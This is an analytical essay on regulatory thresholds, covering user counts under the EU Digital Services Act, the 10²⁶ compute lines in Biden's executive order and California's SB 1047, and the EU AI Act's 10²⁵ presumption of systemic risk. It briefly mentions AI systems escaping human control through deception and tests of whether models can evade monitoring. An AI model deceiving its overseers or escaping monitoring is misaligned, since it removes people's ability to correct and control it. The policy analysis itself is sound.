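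Thresholds that look precise can depend on how users are counted. Zalando had either 30 million or 83 million users depending on the method, so the method decided which side of the 45 million threshold it was on, and the company bore the consequences of lacking better data. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that without a common method, the law applied unevenly. This is also a complaint about equality, because two platforms with the same real reach could get different duties if one kept better records.

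Amazon and Zalando have both appealed to the Court of Justice, which considers only points of law. Zalando filed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Brandstätter (2025), in *Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling*, expected Zalando to challenge the method of counting users and the burden of proof. Tar (2026), in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, reported Amazon's appeal on 2 February.

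The Commission has also appealed in the Amazon case, although the Commission won. MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026) reports its argument that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge certain provisions of the act in this way. The Commission had told the General Court that Amazon was really attacking the extra duties, which it said had no direct legal link to the designation. The judges disagreed, because the threshold determines who has those duties. If the Commission wins this point, companies may find it harder to challenge a threshold and its consequences in the same case, as a complaint of unequal treatment must.

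### The dispute over "systemic risk"

Scholars disagree about how much the Amazon ruling settled. Palumbo, in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, argues that it separated systemic risk under the Digital Services Act from systemic risk in financial regulation, which depends on connections between institutions. For platforms, the test is now the scale and impact of the harm, and connections matter only if they increase that harm. Palumbo also thinks the ruling implies that the act's list of systemic risks is complete, but admits that the judges did not say so explicitly.

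Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, agrees that connections between companies are not required, but thinks Palumbo draws too broad a conclusion. The Court rejected one use of the comparison with banks, but the act still resembles financial supervision because it singles out a few large companies, makes them act before harm occurs, and leaves the authorities wide discretion. Stanescu adds that the judges discussed only the listed risks because only those were at issue, so they did not decide whether the list is complete.

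Stanescu's reading of the list seems safer, since Amazon's case did not depend on any unlisted risk. Palumbo and Stanescu are closer on the meaning of "systemic" than they first appear, because Palumbo describes what makes a risk systemic, while Stanescu describes how authorities supervise the companies that create it.

The question matters beyond platforms because, as Palumbo notes, the EU's AI Act also uses the concept of systemic risk. If courts interpret the concept the same way there, an AI developer could not avoid the Act's stricter obligations by showing that its model was unconnected to anyone else's. Connections could still count because they can create scale. For example, if thousands of companies build products on one model, a flaw in it can reach all their customers.

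### From user numbers to training compute

Much of the legal reasoning in the Amazon case would help a government defend an AI threshold. European judges would probably accept a single numerical threshold in a complex field, even if a more careful test were possible. They would also be unlikely to exempt a developer from the obligations because it had a good safety record or because smaller competitors were more reckless.

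The link to harm is harder to establish for training compute than for a platform's user count. User count directly measures how many people a platform's content might reach, and the judges in Amazon's case didn't need further evidence because a shop with more visitors can obviously expose more people to a dangerous product. Training compute is an input that tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model may be more dangerous, but each step needs evidence. Better training methods or distillation can weaken the first link, and good safeguards can weaken the second.

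A threshold of 45 million users would miss some serious AI risks, so it doesn't follow that AI laws should count users instead. One person could harm millions with a model that gives real help in making a biological weapon. A model used only inside the company that developed it has no public users, but it could still cause serious harm if someone stole it or if it carried out a cyberattack. The Court's definition of systemic risk would cover both cases, since it depends on how many people could be harmed, which can be far more than the number of users.

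For other AI harms, the number of users would be a better threshold than compute. If the concern is that chatbots mislead voters or encourage vulnerable people to hurt themselves, a small model in a very popular app may matter more than a huge model with a few thousand scientific users. A legislator who wants to address both kinds of harm probably needs two thresholds, each with its own duties.

When the danger is severe, compute is also a better threshold than user numbers because it can be measured earlier. The Digital Services Act averages user numbers over six months, which is tolerable for an online shop because its audience usually grows gradually. An AI model can be dangerous on the day its training ends, when it has no users but its developer already knows how much compute was used to train it.

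## US compute thresholds: the 2023 executive order and California's vetoed SB 1047

In October 2023, President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* required developers of the largest AI models to tell the federal government about their training plans and safety tests. The main threshold was 10²⁶ operations. A year later, California's legislature used the same number in SB 1047, which would have imposed much heavier duties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). Both are still useful for judging compute thresholds, because there are now three years of evidence on which models a 10²⁶ threshold would cover and which it would miss.

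### What the executive order required

The order concerned "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

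Nobody can apply a definition like that to a model that doesn't exist yet, so Biden added numerical thresholds for officials to use until the Secretary of Commerce set new ones. Developers had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the period, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would take about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations.

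The reports had to cover current and planned training, how the model's parameters were protected against theft, and the results of tests in which experts try to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters. The reporting provisions didn't require developers to make their models safer or give officials the power to block a release.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that by the end of 2024 no known model had crossed 10²⁶ and about twenty had crossed 10²⁵. A threshold above every existing model can make sense as a precaution. The reporting duty also applied to companies that intended to build such a model, so the first one to plan a training run of that size would have had to tell the government before the model existed.

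### The lower line for biological models

The order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the strings of letters that represent DNA and proteins. This is a thousand times lower than the general threshold.

A language model trained with 10²³ operations is small by current standards, but a biological model trained with the same number may be among the strongest in its field. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a language model with 10 billion parameters passes 10²³ operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens. Those tokens cover many subjects besides biology, whereas the biological model is trained entirely on genes or proteins.

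The 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. This split fits the non-discrimination requirement well, because a single threshold would treat different situations alike. At 10²⁶ it would have missed every biological model in existence, and at 10²³ it would have required reports on many harmless chatbots. The type of training data is also a factual criterion that serves the order's purpose.

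The details are harder to defend. Biden gave no reason for setting the lower threshold by a factor of 1,000 rather than 100 or 10,000. He also did not define "primarily", so a developer could perhaps have avoided the lower threshold by adding enough ordinary text. Models trained mainly on computer code had no lower threshold, although the order listed cyberattacks as a danger. The lower threshold also fit poorly with the order's definition of the models it covered, since many biological models have fewer than tens of billions of parameters and only narrow uses. It had much effect only if the words "any model" in the interim rule overrode that definition.

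The order also commissioned a study of AI and biological risk from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. The Academies reported in 2025 that existing biological tools could help design toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch, largely because suitable data was lacking. Later that year, researchers used genome models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. Those viruses are no danger to people, but they show that such findings can quickly become outdated.

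The largest biological models published by then had used roughly 10²⁴ operations, ten times the lower threshold and a hundredth of the general threshold. The lower threshold was therefore about right for identifying the largest models, but it is less clear that the largest models are the most dangerous. Researchers have used much smaller protein-design tools to redesign known toxins so that they evade the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Some developers also leave viruses that infect humans out of the training data, which reduces the danger without changing the number of operations.

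### SB 1047: compute and cost together

SB 1047 would have required much more than reporting. The bill's text, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down fully, hire an outside auditor every year, and report incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

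SB 1047's duties would have applied to a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost condition would have protected developers that could not afford an audit and a compliance team. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the dollar figure would have risen only with inflation.

SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. At a price of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, these two thresholds are the same. But the price of computing tends to fall. If it halves, $100 million buys 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations would no longer be covered, even though it would be no safer.

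The agency couldn't have fixed this. If it had lowered *C* to 10²⁵ because smaller models had become dangerous, a training run of that size would have cost only $10 million at the original price, so the cost condition would still have exempted it. The agency could have made the law cover fewer models by raising *C*, but lowering *C* below 10²⁶ would have added none unless computing became more expensive.

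An earlier draft of the bill avoided this problem. Pistillo and Villalobos report that the May 2024 version also covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. That test would have kept tracking models' ability as training methods improved. But developers and officials would have had to predict a model's performance before training it, and legislators chose a threshold that was more certain but less accurate.

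The bill set a lower threshold for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. It made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model responsible for the result as a developer if the extra training used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. That compute threshold is high, at 30% of the 10²⁶ operations used to define a covered model. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of the original training run and rarely more than 14%. The bill also gave the original developer duties for some versions made by others, which mattered most to open-weight developers.

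### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill was under-inclusive, because a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" (Newsom 2024).

Newsom also thought the bill was too broad. It applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether anyone used the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

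The over-inclusion objection is the weaker one for the harms in this bill. A shop that uses a large model to answer questions about refunds is a low-risk user, but the same model might help someone else make a weapon. The developer's tests measure what the model can do, which doesn't depend on how the shop uses it. Considering the setting in which a model is used makes more sense for harms that arise from that use, such as an unfair decision about a loan.

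The criticism that SB 1047 covered too few models was already partly right in 2024. Small, specialised biological models were clearly potentially dangerous, but the bill had no equivalent of the executive order's lower compute threshold for them. The legislature could have added one. The veto instead blocked the duties on the largest models and put none on smaller ones, which treats all models equally but leaves every dangerous model unregulated.

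In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he asked for a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ compute threshold but mostly required disclosure.

Whether the objection holds beyond biology depends on how well training compute predicts how dangerous a general-purpose model is. Experts disagreed about this in 2024, and much of the best evidence has come out since.

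### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the most detailed case for compute thresholds. They start from scaling laws, which are relationships found by experiment between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicts text. Prediction error, called "loss", falls steadily as compute rises. A model with lower loss usually does better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goals. People are also likely to use a more capable model more widely and rely on it more, so its failures matter more.

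The amount of compute used is known early and is easy to check. A threshold based on it is also hard to evade, because using less compute with the same design and training method produces a weaker model. Since compute costs money, the threshold mostly spares small companies.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for danger, so they would use the threshold mainly to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. They would also let it trigger some precautions, provided that developers can drop any that prove unnecessary.

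The executive order fits this description, since it required little beyond information. SB 1047 fits less well because, although its ban on unreasonably risky releases depended on a model's actual danger, compute and cost alone triggered the requirements for the protocol, the shutdown capability and the annual audit. These duties were heavier than the order's, so a developer wrongly caught by the first filter would have had a stronger complaint under the bill.

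The argument depends largely on the phrase "with a given design and training method". If two developers use the same methods in the same year, the one with more compute will probably have the stronger model. The comparison is much less reliable across different years or between developers with different methods, and a law has to work in both cases.

### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then led AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Hooker objected that many techniques greatly improve performance but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" (quoted in Pistillo and Villalobos), because they add nothing to the count of training compute. Hooker concluded that a fixed threshold will become outdated and should at least change as the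 field does.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's paper raised relevant challenges but neglected the purpose of compute thresholds. If the threshold is only a first filter, later tests can exclude models that it should not have caught. But Hooker's objection is mainly about models that the threshold misses, because the techniques in question make a model stronger without moving it above the threshold.

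A fixed threshold can also cover more and more models over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, up from about twenty at the end of 2024. Many of those models would be far behind the frontier at the time.

Those extra models are not over-inclusion if a given ability is equally dangerous whenever it appears, because a model trained with 10²⁵ operations in 2028 will be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024. But if society adapts, by repairing software or screening DNA orders, an ability that was alarming in 2024 may matter much less by 2028. Heim and Koessler accept both possibilities and say it is not obvious whether a compute threshold should move up or down over time.

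### How fast the same ability becomes cheaper

The reason to lower a threshold is improving algorithmic efficiency. Researchers keep finding better model designs, training methods and data, so developers need less compute each year for the same result.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. The gain is difficult to measure because a benchmark can't show which new model is better once they all score nearly 100%, and old and new models have often been tested on different benchmarks. The paper puts models and benchmarks on one scale, much as chess ratings compare players who have never played each other. If model A narrowly beats model B on an easy test, and B does as well as model C on a hard one, the method can compare A with C. The paper then compares how much compute developers needed to reach a given score in different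 years.

If a capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, it will need 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. With a sixfold improvement each year, it would need 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³, operations after three years. The rate is uncertain, so it helps to consider a slower and a faster one as well.

| Years later | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
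|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 10²³ |

At one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, the sixfold rate lowers the cost from $100 million to about $460,000 in three years, even if chips get no cheaper. SB 1047's cost condition would then exempt a model with the same ability that had justified the law. At the threefold rate the cost still falls to $3.7 million, so this conclusion does not depend much on the exact rate.

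The calculation assumes that the past average rate will continue, but it might slow down as researchers use up the easy improvements, or speed up as AI does more of the research. It also assumes that a method that saves compute on a huge model saves as much on a small one. Finally, it treats ability as a single overall score, but the compute needed for the skills to make a biological weapon could fall faster or slower than the compute needed for the skills in the average benchmark.

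The compute figures are also uncertain, because companies rarely publish them and outsiders have to estimate them. If the estimates are too high by the same factor in every year, the error doesn't affect the rate of improvement, but if they are too high mainly for recent models, developers have become more efficient than the data suggests.

### Compute that the count leaves out

To account for distillation and similar methods, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators allow for compute savings of up to about tenfold when a developer builds a model from an earlier one. Regulators might then treat a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations as if it had used 2 × 10²⁶, which would put it above the executive order's threshold. Combining this adjustment with the sixfold yearly gain could count some savings twice, because some of the models behind the sixfold estimate may have learned from stronger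 ones.

The thresholds also leave out the compute a model uses when it answers. Developers can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at this stage can usually make up for about 100 times less training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations might then perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

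The extra compute adds to the cost of every answer. If an answer normally costs one cent, using a thousand times more compute raises that to ten dollars. That would make a free chatbot with millions of users too expensive to run, but a criminal who needs one working attack on a bank could easily afford it. A training threshold is therefore a better measure of what a model can do cheaply for everyone than of what it can do for one determined person.

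Capability tests have the same problem as compute thresholds. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much compute an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. An evaluator who tests with little compute could therefore clear a model that is dangerous when someone runs it with more. A capability threshold needs to specify how much compute testers must use.

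### Anthropic's models below the line

The strongest evidence against a threshold of 10²⁶ operations came from Anthropic, which would have to comply with it. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms and said that public estimates of Anthropic's compute had usually been too high.

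The sixfold estimate makes this less surprising. Suppose a Claude model used 5 × 10²⁵ operations, a number invented for illustration. After three years of sixfold gains a year, it would match a model trained by 2023 methods with about 10²⁸ operations. That is a hundred times the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order, but the operations the Claude model actually used would still be below the threshold.

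Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than the model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Continuing the earlier growth in pretraining compute would have taken about 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI was short of chips, and its researchers had found ways to improve a model with less compute.

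One of those ways is reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, against 149 for o3. The companies measure loss on different text and the test conditions varied, so small gaps mean little. The gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is large, though, and is evidence against judging a model by its pretraining.

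In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining, because the later stages took little compute at the time and developers often repeat them. That advice is now outdated, but counting every stage wouldn't fix the 10²⁶ threshold either. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification from Anthropic that its figure already includes the later stages.

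Another commenter in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, observed that "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's very strongest models to have exceeded 10²⁶. A threshold there might still have covered the top model while missing others close behind it. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company needs a great deal of compute for the experiments that make its training efficient, and counting only the compute used in one model's training run omits those experiments.

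Newsom's prediction was therefore right about size but less so about specialisation, since the models below the threshold include general-purpose ones from one of the richest AI companies in the world. This is a serious problem for non-discrimination, because the cost of an audit can justify exempting a small developer but not a large one that trains efficiently. A rival with an equally capable but less efficiently trained model would still have to comply.

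Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models, and that the company had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026, the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most other developers because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes the proposal more credible than a request to regulate only competitors. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need only 10²⁵ in about fifteen months, so the lower threshold would soon need another review.

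Radar Digital reports that Kaplan, writing about how to limit the pace of AI development, wanted to combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and checks on how much AI contributes to building its successors. These measures track the danger more closely than compute does, but outsiders find them harder to verify. The nonprofit evaluator METR had unusually good access when it examined AI's contribution to AI development at Anthropic. Even so, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Developers also keep their compute figures secret, but a law can more easily require a single number than access to a company's research.

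### The first dangerous model and the cheaper ones after it

A high compute threshold can still cover the first dangerous model even as the compute needed to build one falls. The largest developers benefit from better algorithms too, and they combine them with far more compute than anyone else. So one of them will probably be the first to reach a new ability, and a regulator who watches a few companies will probably see it. After that, developers with less and less compute can reach the same ability.

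Followers can move faster than the efficiency figures suggest because they can copy what works. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. Besides using distillation, they adopt methods that American companies have already proved, so they avoid paying for the failed experiments.

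If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.8 in seven months, from 10²⁶ to 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. A regulator who learns of a new danger from the first model to show it may therefore have less than a year before another developer reproduces it below the threshold. That is enough time to warn hospitals and repair some software, but probably not to pass a law.

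A threshold meant to catch only the first model with a dangerous ability should sit just below the leading developers' training runs. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that 10²⁶ operations was already too high for that by 2026. A threshold meant to catch every model with the ability would have to fall about sixfold a year, and within three years it would cover developers who spend less than a million dollars on training. Officials could not audit all these developers, and the heavy duties in SB 1047 would be out of proportion to most of their models.

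A later model that matches an earlier one's abilities with less compute may be more or less dangerous than the first, depending on what has changed since. If anyone can already download a model with the same abilities, a new one adds little danger. SB 1047 similarly did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Other defences may also be in place. The executive order, for example, encouraged DNA suppliers to screen their orders, which protects people whatever the size of the model that designed the sequence. But if the first developer kept its model behind strong safeguards and the later model has none, the later model is more dangerous, and its lower training compute is no reason to exempt it.

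## The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, also relies on training compute, but exceeding its threshold of 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Newsom objected that SB 1047 would cover harmless uses of large models and miss dangerous small ones. In principle, the EU's provisions answer both objections, but they depend on officials using their powers and keeping the threshold up to date.

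### What providers of the most advanced models must do

The act regulates "providers" of general-purpose models. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. All of them must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how the model works. If the model poses systemic risk, Article 55 adds four more duties, which the European Commission lists in its answers to companies' questions. The provider must:

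- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harmful things;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and intrusion.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

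The presumption applies only to general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. That figure is only an indication. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations just to transcribe speech is too narrow to qualify, and a model below 10²³ qualifies if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks.

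This definition leaves out narrow models, however dangerous they are. The guidelines exclude a model that only simulates weather or physical systems, and the same reasoning would probably exclude one trained only on DNA sequences. The Commission can't add such a model later, because its power to add models covers only general-purpose ones. Biden's order had a separate, lower threshold for biological models, so on this point it matched the danger more closely than the EU's systemic-risk rules do.

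### How a model enters and leaves the group

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. This count includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by software, often another AI model). *Recital 111*, in the act's preamble, describes compute as one of several possible approximations for capability and adds that people may understand a model's full capabilities only after its release.

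The European Commission's *Article 52* page describes the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can learn this before training starts. With the notification, it may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk.

A provider that contests the presumption bears the burden of proof. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecast results if training has not finished, and asks whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

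A provider can't rebut the presumption by pointing to safeguards, such as its model's refusal to help with weapons, because the Commission regards the model as still posing the risk that the safeguards reduce. This seems right for equal treatment, because otherwise one of two developers with identical models could avoid the systemic-risk classification by adding a filter, and would then have no duty under Article 55 to keep the filter working.

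The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's scientific panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, the model's autonomy, and the tools it can use. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, examines the criterion of reach. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market through its reach once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. That presumption settles only one of the criteria, and the Commission still has to decide whether to designate the model.

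| | Model above 10²⁵ operations | Model below 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The law presumes systemic risk | The provider has no systemic-risk duties |
| Who must produce evidence | The provider, to get the model out | The Commission, to bring the model in |
| When the duties start | When the model meets the condition | When the provider learns of the designation |
| How the duties can end | The Commission accepts the provider's arguments | The Commission reassesses the model, six months later at the earliest |

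In the earlier example of 100 models, the threshold caught 5 harmless models and missed 3 dangerous ones. If the developers of those 5 rebutted the presumption and the Commission designated the 3 missed models, the duties would apply to exactly the 10 dangerous models. The threshold would then determine only who has to gather the evidence. For models above it, that is the developer, who knows the model best and will gain from a successful rebuttal.

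Amazon asked for a similar case-by-case assessment when it challenged the Digital Services Act, and the judges accepted the Commission's view that this would be too slow. The AI Act avoids most of the delay by keeping the duties in force while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. A provider that succeeds is released from the duties only from the day it learns of the decision, so until then it must comply with them for a model that should not have been in the group.

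### Errors that can remain

The correction for under-inclusion will probably work less well than the one for over-inclusion. In the example, 5 developers have a reason to contact the Commission, but the 3 with dangerous models below the threshold have a reason to keep quiet and no duty to notify, so officials must find those models themselves.

The two tests also measure a model's ability relative to other models, not its danger. The European Commission expects the threshold for "high-impact capabilities" to rise as models improve. A model that can help a novice make a biological weapon could therefore leave the group only because other models have become much better. That would be a mistake if the stronger models had good safeguards and this one had none.

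A rising bar could also leave two equally capable models with different duties because of their age. Suppose a company's model was among the best in 2025 and is mediocre by 2027, when a competitor releases one with the same abilities. The competitor can argue in its notification that its model is not near the top. The older model was near the top when its provider notified, and the provider has no right to request reassessment now, because Article 52 gives that right only for models that the European Commission designated. The Commission has softened this by saying that it may consider later information and set conditions for a future reassessment.

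### Distilled and modified models

Distillation can keep a capable model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold under the EU's counting rules. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, but not the compute used to train the model that generated the data.

Suppose a developer uses a model with 1 trillion parameters to generate 1 trillion tokens of text. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so this takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The developer then trains a model with 100 billion parameters on that text and 5 trillion other tokens, which takes another 3.6 × 10²⁴. The total is 5.6 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold of 10²⁵, even if training the larger model took 10²⁶. The new model might still be nearly as good as the larger one at some tasks, but only designation could then classify it as a model with systemic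 risk.

The Commission's guidelines use a relative threshold for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one has high-impact capabilities too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties. The Commission says it chose a relative figure to treat models with different numbers of parameters equally.

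Under the usual formula for compute, the rule treats models trained on the same amount of data equally, whatever their size, and is more lenient towards models trained on more data. Let *N* be the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens in the original training and *d* the number in the modification. The original training takes 6*ND* operations and the modification takes 6*Nd*, so the ratio is *d* ÷ *D* and the size of the model cancels out. A modifier therefore becomes a provider if it uses more than a third as much data as the original developer. If two models of different sizes were each trained on 3 trillion tokens, a modifier of either can use 1 trillion before becoming a provider. If the larger one was instead trained on 15 trillion, its modifier can use 5 trillion.

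If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, and that model posed systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, this is a tenth of the threshold that would apply if the modifier knew the figure. As with Zalando's user count, missing data counts against the company, though in this case the data belongs to someone else.

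The one-third figure will also miss most of the modifications that matter. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning rarely takes more than 14% of the original compute, and the Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach a third. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute. The guidelines' underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which could cover the removal of safeguards. The compute figure is only an indication of such a change, so officials could in principle decide that a modification below it meets the test.

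Different rules apply to the original provider. The Commission treats everything a provider builds from one large pretraining run as the same model, even if the company sells a later version under a new name. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission acknowledges that a version released now could still get the extra time. Two companies could release equally capable models on the same day in 2026, and only the one with the newer pretraining run would have to comply at once. The Commission justifies its definition on grounds of legal certainty, because it is hard to say when an update becomes a new model. That is a fair reason for a difference in treatment that ends in August 2027.

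### What officials have done so far

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. It doesn't require the Commission to publish its decisions on providers' arguments. The Commission's guidance explains how rebuttal and designation work, but gives no figures for how often either has succeeded. A competitor may therefore see that a model is not on the list but not know why, which makes it hard to check whether officials treat similar models alike.

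The Commission seems to have given designation low priority. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported that the criteria for designating models had moved down the list of priorities for the year in an internal Commission document from February. Officials can still use the criteria already in Annex XIII, but companies just below the threshold have less guidance on what could lead to their designation.

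The Commission could not formally investigate or fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Soares reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, had 145 staff in July, 38 of them in its AI safety team. The Commission asked for 38 more people, subject to the 2027 budget.

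Much therefore depends on what companies choose to report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and they wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Providers may currently choose how they estimate compute, so a company whose model comes out at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by one method and 1.1 × 10²⁵ by another has an incentive to report the lower figure, which is below the 10²⁵ threshold.

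Articles 51 and 52 do not exempt small companies from the threshold, even after amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Those amendments, covered in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), simplify paperwork for small and medium-sized firms with "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category for uses such as hiring and policing. The European Commission also mentions free access to supervised test environments and special consideration when authorities set penalties.

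Leaving out the developer's size fits the purpose of the systemic-risk rules, because having few employees does not make a developer's model safer. It also means a small firm can face the same four duties as Google. At the price used earlier of one dollar per 10¹⁸ operations, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford.

### Raise the number, or lower it?

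The preamble describes 10²⁵ as an "initial threshold" that should change over time. Under Article 51(3), the European Commission "shall" amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so by a delegated act, which is legislation the Commission adopts under powers the main law gives it. The Commission has said that it could change the value, add thresholds, or do both.

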